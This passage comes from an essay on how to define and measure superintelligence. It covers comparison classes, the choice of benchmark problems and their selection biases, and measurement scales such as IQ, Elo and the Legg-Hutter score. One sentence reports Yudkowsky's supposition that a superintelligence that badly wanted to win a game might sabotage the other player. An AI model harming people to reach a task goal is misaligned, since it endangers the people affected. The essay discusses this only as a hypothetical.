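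Defining superintelligence as "smarter than humans" also leaves open how to score the humans. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 very hard problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading model on this benchmark, did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. Whether it beat the humans therefore depends on which score is used. Current models are far stronger, but the same ambiguity would arise for any system that scored between the two.

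Pooling can raise the human score a lot. If each of eight teams solves 20% of the problems and their successes are independent, together they solve 83%. If they all solve the same problems, the pooled score stays at 20%. Pooling also gives the humans eight attempts at each problem, so a fair comparison would allow the machine eight attempts too.

### A research field with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar by comparing ASI with large collectives of human experts. Their standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, so beating a poorly coordinated group isn't enough. If one member would do better alone than the group, that member's performance becomes the standard.

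One proposal illustrates the bar with an imaginary contest. Tens of thousands of experts work together on a single problem for ten years, using the technology, textbooks and other cultural resources of 2010. The machine must reliably outperform them and should need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The group is about the size of a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.

Suppose the group has 30,000 members. In ten years they do 300,000 expert-years of work, and the machine has one year to do better. If a company ran 1,000 copies of an expert-level AI at ten times human speed, they would do only 10,000 expert-years of work that year, so they would probably fail. A million copies at human speed would do more than three times as much work as the humans.

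A small group of expert-level machines therefore falls short of the bar, but a large enough group may meet it. Genewein and colleagues accept this. They allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and they find it hard to argue that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would fall short of ASI. They leave open how much near-identical copies can gain from working together, since human groups benefit from members with different specialities.

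The contest uses 2010 technology because better tools and education would otherwise keep making people more capable and raising the standard the machine must meet. The limit also rules out building an ASI to solve the problem, a shortcut that Genewein and colleagues consider beyond the group's resources.

Fixing the date also keeps a machine from losing its status when people later get better tools. But the bar becomes less relevant over time. By 2040, an ordinary company using AI might outperform the 2010 research field. A machine that narrowly beat that field would then count as an ASI despite having little advantage over the people around it.

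### Aguirre's and Bostrom's collective standards

Aguirre reserves "full AGI" for a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He notes that no individual can do this, but a large group of top experts could by combining their abilities. He describes superintelligence as "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise". As a minimum, he suggests picturing many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed.

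A machine that equals human experts at everything but never surpasses them would be a full AGI by Aguirre's definition, but arguably a form of superintelligence by that of Genewein and colleagues, between their AGI and their ASI. Two people could therefore agree about everything this machine can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

Bostrom has a separate term for groups, "collective superintelligence". The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Collective superintelligence* summarises it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* explains that corporations come closest to this kind of superintelligence, but that Bostrom reserves the term for systems much more powerful than existing human groups. A present-day corporation can't qualify, because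 it is itself a current system and can't outperform itself.

Bostrom ties this standard to the early twenty-first century. He allows that present-day humanity might approach superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. He sets a separate standard for groups. A single artificial mind qualifies as superintelligent if it greatly outperforms individual human minds so, oddly, it could be less capable than a large company that doesn't qualify.

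| Definition | Humans to beat | Technology they may use | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts working on one task for ten years | That of 2010 | Reliably better, and perhaps ten times faster |
| Aguirre, superintelligence | Collective human expertise | Not specified | "Far surpassing", with no figure |
| Bostrom, collective superintelligence | Any existing group or other cognitive system | That of the early twenty-first century | "Vastly" better, with no figure |

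All three definitions compare the machine with a strong group of humans and require some further lead. Only Genewein and colleagues give a number for that lead, and it applies to speed. A machine whose results were reliably but only slightly better than the research field's would meet their standard if it worked fast enough.

### Humanity with all its tools

The strongest comparison class is everyone alive, using every available tool. If those tools include the machine, people can copy its answers, so they can always do at least as well. No machine can then outperform them, so none meets the definition.

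Genewein and colleagues consider a "human obsolescence" definition that avoids this problem. Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as together with a large group of humans. A system that scores 90 alone and 95 with their help fails. If their help raises its score only to 90.01, it presumably passes, though "virtually" doesn't specify how large the difference may be.

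They reject this definition for two reasons. First, it sets a higher bar than their own, possibly a much higher one, because people using AI to extend their abilities might keep adding something useful long after AI had overtaken every research field. Second, it encourages a mistake about what obsolescence means. Even if humans could no longer improve an ASI's cognitive work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. The second reason is more an objection to the name than to the test. The first is more serious for anyone who wants to know when AI overtakes human organisations, since under this definition that could happen long before any system counted as an ASI.

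### Why a stronger comparison class works, and what it costs

A stronger comparison class doesn't remove the epsilon. If the collective scores C and the best individual scores H, a system that scores C + ε still qualifies, however small ε is, but its lead over the best individual is C − H + ε. Suppose the best person scores 100 on some task and the research field scores 400. A machine that scores 401 beats the field by one point and the best person by 301.

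The system is still epsilon-smarter than its comparison class, but it is no longer a trivial case. The gap between the group and the individual serves as a margin, so the definition doesn't have to specify its size, and a test only has to show whether the system or the group did better.

Groups are much better than individuals at designing airliners, but no better at holding a conversation in real time. On tasks where groups have no advantage, Genewein and colleagues' standard is also the best individual's performance, and a tiny lead in quality is enough to meet it. Their speed requirement doesn't help with conversation, because people can't usefully converse at ten times the normal pace. Comparing machines with groups therefore rules out trivial cases only if the problem class contains enough tasks at which groups do much better than individuals.

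The drawback is that nobody can hold the contest. At $200,000 per expert-year, 300,000 expert-years would cost $60 billion for a single task, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The experts would also have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. Even if the machine won, a critic could say that a better-organised group would have beaten it.

The historical record offers a partial substitute. For about 25 years, computer scientists failed to settle the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. AI succeeded there where a research field had not, but the field never put tens of thousands of coordinated people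 to work on the problem, and most tasks have no comparable record. A judge would usually have to estimate what the imaginary experts would have achieved, and the error in that estimate could easily be larger than the machine's lead.

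## Choosing the problems on which it must beat them

One way to exclude the one-point machine is to require a large margin over humans on some class of problems. Whether this works depends on the class. Requiring a large margin at arithmetic would admit a pocket calculator, while requiring one at noughts and crosses would exclude every possible machine, because people can already play that game perfectly.

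### Room for a lead

A machine can at best draw against a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, however intelligent it is. If a definition of superintelligence requires a machine to outperform humans on every task, and noughts and crosses is one of the tasks, no machine can meet it.

The same problem arises on any test with a maximum score, because no machine can lead by more than the difference between the maximum and the human standard. When human scores are already close to the maximum, this ceiling effect rules out a large lead. If the best human scores 97 out of 100, for example, no machine can meet a required margin of 20 points.

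Yudkowsky allows for it with a ladder of five levels of performance within a domain.

| Level | Performance in the domain |
|---|---|
| Optimal | Perfect, with no room for improvement |
| Strongly superhuman | Well ahead of every human |
| Weakly superhuman | Usually beats every human, and always beats most of them |
| Par-human | Roughly level with most people, ahead on some things and behind on others |
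| Subhuman | Behind most people |

He counts a machine as superintelligent if, in every cognitive domain, it is either strongly superhuman or optimal. A machine that is far ahead of humans everywhere else therefore still qualifies if it draws at noughts and crosses. The one-point machine does not qualify, because it is only weakly superhuman in domains that leave room for a bigger lead.

How far a superintelligence can outperform humans at a task depends on which actions the task includes. In noughts and crosses, it can't choose squares better than a person who plays perfectly. But Yudkowsky remarks that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game might sabotage the other player. If the task is to make a particular person lose by any means, a superintelligence could be much better at it than humans.

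The words "or optimal" let a trivial program count as superintelligent if the tasks are easy enough. Suppose someone replaces "every cognitive domain" with a fixed list of noughts and crosses, single-digit addition and the spelling of common words. A very simple program is optimal at all three, so it qualifies. The rule excludes such programs only if many of the tasks on the list leave room for a large lead. Applying it also requires knowing the best possible performance on a task. A computer can check every possible game of noughts and crosses, but nobody has worked out perfect play in chess, so nobody can tell whether a chess program is optimal or merely far better than people.

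A perfect score on an exam is a weaker achievement than optimal play, because the exam may be too easy to measure any further ability. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has six problems worth seven points each. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 (Chen, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, 2026). In 2026, systems from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, scored 42. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42 (InternetUA, *Наздогнав людей*, 2026).

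Under a bare comparison, neither system beat the best human, and no later system could have done better on that paper. Under Yudkowsky's rule, both systems are optimal on the exam, as are seven teenage contestants. The result shows that AI can match the best young contestants on new problems of this kind. It doesn't show whether the systems are level with those contestants or vastly better at mathematics, or which system is stronger. InternetUA adds that an investor, Deedy Das, gave the problems to four more AI models and reported 42 points for each.

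Harder problems would leave a machine some room to outperform students, and so would a different measure, such as speed. Contestants have nine hours in all. A machine that produced a perfect paper in nine minutes would be 60 times faster than a student who took the full time to get the same score.

### All tasks, nearly all, or the average

Calculators are already far better than humans at arithmetic, so requiring a larger margin won't exclude them. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, uses the word "savant" for a computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. In his diagram of 20 domains, a savant beats humans in two and a superintelligence beats them in 17. The diagram is only an illustration, but it suggests how he reads Bostrom's phrase "virtually all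 domains of interest". It doesn't show how to classify a system that beats humans in ten.

The table shows a hypothetical machine's lead over the best human on ten tests. The best human scores 100 on each, and the definition requires a lead of 20 points.

| Test | Machine's lead |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | +300 |
| Recall of facts | +150 |
| Programming | +60 |
| Mathematics | +50 |
| Translation | +40 |
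| Medical diagnosis | +30 |
| Legal analysis | +25 |
| Planning a long project | +5 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0 (both play perfectly) |
| Reading cluttered pictures | −30 |

Whether this machine is superintelligent depends on how the definition combines the ten results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| 20 points ahead on every test | Fails on three tests |
| 20 points ahead, or perfect, on every test | Fails on two tests |
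| 20 points ahead, or perfect, on at least nine tests | Fails, with eight |
| 20 points ahead, or perfect, on at least eight tests | Passes |
| 20 points ahead on average | Passes, with an average of 63 |

Requiring a lead on "every" task excludes savants completely, but the definition becomes harder to satisfy as the list grows. If a machine has an independent 99% chance of achieving the required lead on each task, it has a 37% chance of doing so on all of 100 tasks and a 0.004% chance on all of 1,000. A long list could exclude almost any machine because of a single odd weakness.

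Defining superintelligence as beating humans on "virtually all" tasks allows for odd weaknesses, but the writer has to say how many, and the exceptions may be the tasks that matter. If the definition allowed exceptions on one task in ten, a machine that is hopeless at designing AI could still qualify, so the definition would be useless for Good's argument about self-improvement. Someone making that argument could require the machine to beat humans at AI research and allow exceptions only among the other tasks.

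An average is the weakest safeguard. Suppose a calculator scores 10,000 points above the best human at arithmetic and zero on the other nine tests. Its average lead is 910 points, far more than that of the machine in the table. The median lead excludes the calculator, at −100, but still admits the machine, at 35. All these averages also depend on a point meaning the same thing on every test.

### Is machine intelligence too uneven for one line?

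The philosopher Susan Schneider uses "savant" more broadly than Sotos does. Her savant systems include chatbots, which handle far more kinds of task than a calculator and have some superhuman skills, but fail at some things most adults find basic. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel build on her idea and argue that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to rank every system on a single scale.

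They argue that the result depends on how the tasks are weighted. To get one number, someone must divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each, and combine the scores. However carefully this person works, another equally plausible scheme will give a very different answer. For example, if we leave out arithmetic and recall because people already hand both to computers, and triple the weight of pictures because people use their eyes constantly, the invented machine's average lead drops from 63 to 12, and it fails.

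Counting tasks instead of averaging them leaves the same difficulty, because somebody still decides what counts as one task. If the table had five picture tests instead of one, and the machine were 30 points behind on each, the same machine with the same abilities would have the required lead or a perfect score on 8 of 14 tests instead of 8 of 10.

The argument is much weaker against a machine that outperforms humans on every task. Such a machine comes out ahead under any non-negative weights, and its average lead is between its smallest and largest leads on individual tasks. If it leads by at least 20 points on every task, no reweighting can bring its average lead below 20. The choice of weights can change which side comes out ahead only when each side is better at some tasks.

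Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably stay ahead of AI at some tasks for as long as its architecture differs from the human brain's, and they would drop the categories of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. But AI could lead on every task without sharing the brain's architecture, so their expectation is a forecast and doesn't follow from the argument about weights. Anyone who accepts the forecast still has reason to avoid the word "every" in a definition of superintelligence, because a machine could then transform science without ever meeting the definition.

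Making the class of problems as wide as possible does not help either. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can do, while machines can do some things that no person can, such as recovering passwords from the sound of typing or estimating someone's age from an image of the retina. He argues that an agent combining the abilities of the AI programs of 2020 would on average outperform any individual human across all possible problem domains. If he is right, a definition based on that average would have counted such an agent as superintelligent in 2020, which few people would accept.

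The phrase "all possible problems" is even less useful if taken literally. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well when every conceivable problem gets equal weight, so no machine would outperform another. Yampolskiy thinks an AI that can choose among many algorithms would escape the theorem, but a program that chooses among algorithms is also an algorithm, so it isn't obviously exempt. The definition therefore has to exclude some problems, and its writer has to decide which ones.

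### Problems that one side has already failed

Even a varied class of problems with plenty of room for improvement can mislead if people fill it with problems that one side failed to solve. Suppose a machine and a group of mathematicians each attempt the same 200 new problems.

| | Humans solve | Humans don't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Machine solves | 80 | 20 |
| Machine doesn't solve | 50 | 50 |

The humans solve 130 problems and the machine solves 100, so the humans are ahead. If someone keeps only the 70 problems that the humans failed to solve, the machine wins 20 to 0. If someone instead keeps only the 100 that the machine failed to solve, the humans win 50 to 0. Each lead comes entirely from the choice of problems, and it looks unlimited because the losing side has zero.

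Open problems in mathematics are one set of problems that humans have so far failed to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to, or progress on, 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or about 6% of the problems attempted.

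The total of 4,000 is as informative as the 372 because it shows that the model failed to make progress on more than nine in ten problems. Readers who saw only the successes might suppose that the model could solve nearly any open problem. But neither number measures a lead over mathematicians, who had solved none of these problems before the model began. The release can't show how often the model would fail on problems that people have solved.

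The results do establish that AI can produce a large amount of mathematics that people had not produced, across many areas and at low cost. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate the cost per result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. By their count, 90 of the solved problems were among 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics.

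Importance matters here because generations of experts have failed to solve some open problems, while few people have ever tried to solve others. Solving a neglected problem may show little more than that someone spent a few hours on it.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Mathematicians tried to prove it for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), and there was a $1 million prize for a proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude.

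The proof is correct. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and ran the proof through several separate checkers.

This is much better evidence of a lead over a whole research field than a solution to an obscure problem, because humans had seriously tried to solve this one. It is weaker evidence about machines alone, partly because Alpöge was closely involved. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A definition of superintelligence may or may not count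 a win by a person working with a machine.

The proof also doesn't show how far ahead the AI is. It leads by one problem, but its lead in time is however much longer mathematicians would have needed without AI. That might have been two years or two centuries, and nobody can now find out.

### Problems that machines have failed

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google researchers, has the opposite bias. It has 544 questions that look easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote a set of original questions and kept only those that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants of each, with different names or layouts, and again kept only those that some model had failed.

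The researchers also selected questions that favoured people. They had four people answer each original question and kept only those that at least three got right. This filter alone raised the average person's score from 80% to 91%.

Despite both filters, the best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, slightly more than the average person's 91%. The two figures don't cover quite the same questions, because the people answered only the original ones. The models also had an advantage, because Kelly and colleagues filtered the questions with older models, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after data collection ended. Even a perfect score would be only nine points above the human average.

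The models did worse when they had to be right every time. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four, an original and three variants, and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four attempts at each. The best five models averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The people answered each question only once, so there is no matching figure for them, but someone with an independent 9% chance of error on each of 16 attempts would get them all right about a fifth of the time.

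These results show that the best models still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy, and that a small change in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If a definition requires a model to beat people on every task, one kind of question that people reliably get right and the model doesn't is enough to disqualify it, even if someone searched for that kind of question deliberately.

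The selection does matter for claims about how often models fail. Suppose older models fail 1,000 of 100,000 easy questions, and a test consists of only those 1,000. A new model that fails 40 of them has an error rate of 4% on the test. If it also fails 60 of the other 99,000, its error rate on all the easy questions is 0.1%. A reader who took the test as a fair sample would overestimate the model's error rate by a factor of 40.

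Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against reading too much into an AI's strange mistakes. Optical illusions make people see lines of equal length as unequal, and nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. Failures on easy pictures are evidence that an AI lacks a broad lead over humans only if the problem class includes pictures of that kind.

### Tests for a fair class

A problem class can support a claim about a large lead if it is fixed in advance, covers many kinds of task, leaves room above the human standard, and contains problems chosen without regard to which ones humans or AI systems fail. The mathematics contests and the Google test each do well on some of these conditions and badly on others. So does FrontierMath Erdős, which asks AI systems to settle 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős within a fixed budget (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

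| Class | Fixed in advance | Breadth | Room above humans | Chosen by failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 Olympiad | Yes | School-level contest mathematics | None above the best contestants | No |
| OpenAI's 4,000 problems | Unclear | Research mathematics | Ample | Yes, by humans |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Yes | 68 research problems | Ample | Yes, by humans |
| *Humanity's First Exam* | Yes, for most models tested | 20 kinds of elementary task | About 9 points above the average person | Yes, by AI models |

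Fixing the class of problems in advance stops anyone from adding tasks a machine turns out to be good at or removing those it fails, but it doesn't correct a bias already in the class. For example, the Erdős problems were all open in August 2026, so humans start with a score of zero on them no matter how carefully Epoch AI publishes the rules.

A definition that requires breadth needs a list of task types suited to its purpose and a decision about how finely to divide them, because the division can affect a model's overall score. *Humanity's First Exam* has five vision categories out of 20 (25%), but they contain 204 of its 544 questions (38%). A model that is weak at vision therefore scores higher if each category counts equally than if each question does.

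Making a test hard enough for a machine to outscore humans can conflict with choosing its questions fairly. Deleting the questions humans got right is the easiest way to make the test harder for them, but it produces another list of human failures. It is safer to include or exclude whole types of task before either side has attempted them. Noughts and crosses can be excluded, or kept with a perfect score counted as enough, because everyone knows beforehand that humans can play it perfectly. Within each remaining type, the organisers should use questions without selecting among them.

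For mathematics, the organisers might take the first 200 research questions that appear on a public forum after a set date, and give humans and machines a month to work on them. They would have to keep every question, including those that turned out to be easy or impossible for both sides. They would also have to persuade good mathematicians to spend a month on questions they hadn't chosen, which is probably why most comparisons use problems that people have already solved or given up on.

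## Choosing a scale on which a lead can be measured

Suppose the organisers have chosen fair problems and both sides have worked on them. The scores may show beyond doubt that the machine did better, but whether it did much better depends on the scale, because two scales can rank everyone in the same order and still give different sizes for every gap.

### Why an order is not enough

On some test, the median human scores 1, the best human 2 and the machine 4. The machine leads the best human by 2 points, which is twice the best human's lead over the median. The table shows how this ratio changes if we replace the scores with their logarithms or squares.

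| Scores | Median human | Best human | Machine | Machine's lead as a multiple of the best human's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Square | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The order is the same in every row. If the scores represent only an order, every row is equally valid, and anyone who wants a bigger lead can choose a scale that gives one. Suppose the median human scores 50, the best human 100 and the one-point machine 101. The machine's lead over the best human is a fiftieth of the best human's lead over the median. If every score is raised to the 200th power, the machine's lead becomes 6.3 times the best human's lead, and the machine would pass a rule that requires it to be twice as large.

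Ordinary test results have the same problem. Suppose the median human gets 80% of the questions right, the best human 90% and the machine 95%. In percentage points, the machine's lead over the best human is half the best human's lead over the median. If errors are compared by ratio, the two leads are equal, because the best human makes half as many errors as the median human and the machine makes half as many as the best human. The odds of a right answer are 4 to 1, 9 to 1 and 19 to 1, so they rise by 5 and then by 10, which makes the machine's lead twice the best human's. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* makes a similar point about its own index, where a gain of 0.05 means something different at 0.90 than at 0.50.

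Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the scale's structure. The weakest of his four kinds, the nominal scale, uses numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts, so only the other three are relevant here.

| Kind of scale | Changes that leave it intact | Strongest claim it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
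| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | The machine is smarter | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | The machine's lead is twice as large | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | The machine is twice as smart | Length |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two. A day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. But the gap between 10°C and 30°C is twice the gap between 10°C and 20°C in either unit. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) summarises the principle as using only statistics that stay the same when someone switches between equally legitimate representations, such as inches and centimetres.

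Stevens offered a quick test. If a scale still serves its purpose after someone squares all its values, it is not an interval scale. He put intelligence tests among the ordinal scales that try to approximate interval scales. He didn't want to ban averages of such scores, since they often lead to useful results, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

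A definition can avoid the question by naming one test and requiring a lead of 20 points on it. That gives a definite answer, which may be enough to settle a bet, but it doesn't show that 20 points is a large lead.

### IQ and percentiles

IQ looks like a natural scale for superintelligence, and a poll on the prediction-market site Manifold, *How should AI Superintelligence be defined, in terms of IQ?*, uses it. The options include an IQ of 200, "or double the average human IQ", and 2280, which is ten times the highest recorded score according to the poll.

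Doubling an IQ has no meaning, because an IQ is a rank turned into a number. Test makers rank people by their raw scores and then assign numbers that follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84% of people, and someone with 130 better than about 98%. The 100 and the 15 are conventions. If test makers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, an IQ of 200 would be a score of 1,167, and the same performance would be 2.3 times the average instead of twice the average.

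Converting the poll's numbers back into ranks doesn't help. On a bell curve, about one person in 76 billion would have an IQ above 200, and there are only about eight billion people. An IQ of 460, another of the options, corresponds to one person in about 10¹²⁷, a number far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A tester gives a machine an IQ by finding where its raw score falls among human scores. If the machine outscores everyone in the sample, as a superintelligence would, the tester can't use their scores to measure its lead.

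Even among humans, it isn't clear that equal gaps in IQ are equal gaps in ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 table in which Stevens listed raw scores as ordinal and standard scores, which include IQ, as interval with a question mark. The 15 points from 100 to 115 take someone past 34% of the population, while those from 145 to 160 take someone past about 0.13%. The two steps are equal in ability only if ability follows a bell curve, and the scores can't show that it does, because test makers scale them to fit one.

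Percentiles run out at the same point, because they stop at 100.

### Elo ratings

Chess players use a scale on which a gap does have a definite meaning. If one player's Elo rating is d points higher than another's, the formula predicts the share of the points that the stronger player will take, counting a draw as half a point:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in rating points | Expected share of the points | Points won for each point lost |
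|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

Every 400 points added to the gap between two players multiplies the last column by ten, wherever the players are on the scale. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change none of the predictions. Elo is therefore an interval scale, provided that the formula fits the results. It doesn't fit if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, as can happen with strategies in rock-paper-scissors, because no set of ratings can predict all three results.

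The best human chess player has a very small lead. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen's rating in December 2026 was 2804, his lowest since November 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. By the formula, Carlsen would take 51.7% of the points against either of them. He had just lost almost 20 points at a single event, so a machine with a steady rating of 2810 would have been behind him before it and ahead afterwards.

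Chess programs have much higher ratings. In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests them, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. Stockfish is clearly far stronger than Carlsen, but we can't measure its lead by subtracting his rating, which would give 988 points and an expected score of 99.7%. The programs earned their ratings by playing each other, so the zero point of their list has no fixed relation to that of the human list.

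Even lists from the same group can't be compared directly. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess and 3829 in Chess324, two variants that shuffle the pieces' starting positions. Reckless, a rival program, is 8 points ahead of Stockfish on the first list and 7 points behind on the second. Linking the human and machine lists would require games between people and programs. If the 988-point gap were right, Carlsen would average about a third of a point per 100 games, so a precise estimate would require thousands of games.

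Draws make the gap between strong players look smaller. Schröder, in *Diary STC rating list*, reports 27,000 games that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played against other programs. It won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. It won 6.6 games for every loss but scored only 64% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Without the draws, it would have scored 87% and led by about 330 rating points. Because of this ceiling effect, a player that won 2% of its games and drew the rest would lead its opponents by only 7 rating points, even if it played perfectly.

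Elo can also make a small lead look large. A sprinter who always finishes a hundredth of a second ahead of a rival wins every race, so no finite Elo gap is large enough to describe the result. The gap also depends on what counts as one contest. If two players who never draw are 10 points apart in single games, the better one wins about 61% of matches played over 101 games. Ratings based on those matches would put the players about 80 points apart.

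Elo measures how reliably one side wins, and we can infer little from it about how much better that side's work is. It suits the claim that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, as long as the definition specifies the contest. For other purposes it can mislead, because an epsilon-smarter machine could have an enormous Elo lead simply by being consistent.

### Time, cost and team size

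Time is a ratio scale, so a machine that takes a tenth as long as people do when measured in minutes also takes a tenth as long when measured in years. Genewein and colleagues use this scale when they suggest that an ASI should be perhaps ten times faster than a research field.

Measuring time also avoids the hardest part of measuring quality, which is deciding how much better one result is than another. Suppose a team of engineers takes 50 weeks to design a bridge and a machine takes five. A judge only has to rank the two designs by quality. If the machine's design is at least as good, the machine has a tenfold lead.

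The drawback of measuring a lead by time is that a machine can be far ahead in speed with no lead in quality. Chalmers wouldn't count the extra speed as extra intelligence, so a definition based on time needs to specify whether speed alone is enough. This scale also can't measure a lead on problems that people have never finished, because there is no human time to divide by.

Cost is also a ratio scale, but computing prices change quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a machine that does an expert's job for the expert's price today would do it for a quarter of that price next year and about a thousandth after five years. It would eventually pass any required lead in cost without getting better at anything. A definition that uses cost should therefore fix the year of the prices.

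Team size measures the machine by the number of experts whose combined work it matches. This number is a count, and Stevens treated counts as the most basic ratio scale. But a team's output may not be proportional to its size. If output grows with the square root of the number of people, a machine that matches 100 experts does only ten times as much as one expert. The claim that it matches 100 experts is still precise, but it doesn't imply that the machine is 100 times as capable as one expert.

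On tasks where groups have no advantage, such as a reaction-time test, a machine only slightly better than the best person beats a team of any size. Team size is therefore a useful scale only for work that people can share.

### The Legg-Hutter score

All these scales rely on comparisons with humans or contests between players. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define a score for any agent that doesn't depend on how others perform. They start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it is right.

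The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ whose behaviour and rewards are computable and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

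The score favors agents that do well across many environments. Legg and Hutter argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would do very badly because it can only play chess. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards would score higher, since it could learn something in almost every environment. Once the weights are fixed, the gap between two scores also has a clear meaning because it is the difference in weighted expected reward.

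But nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this and present the score as a definition that practical tests can only approximate. They don't know what a human would score, and suggest it might not be very high compared with some learning algorithms. A law that required twice the human score would therefore compare two unknown numbers.

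The score also has an upper limit, which is the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. If humans scored more than half as much as AIXI, no machine could score twice as much as humans. A small gap in score could also reflect a big advantage. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe can add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ (about 8 × 10⁻³¹) to an agent's score, even if the agent succeeds there and every human fails.

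Another difficulty is that K depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for a long program. But it can change the weights a great deal, because a 20-bit change in K multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its first action. It describes an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. An agent that takes the rewarded action then scores above 0.999, and an agent that takes the other scores below 0.001, even if the two are otherwise identical.

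Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of reference machine. An AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum under another. They concluded that the score is entirely subjective.

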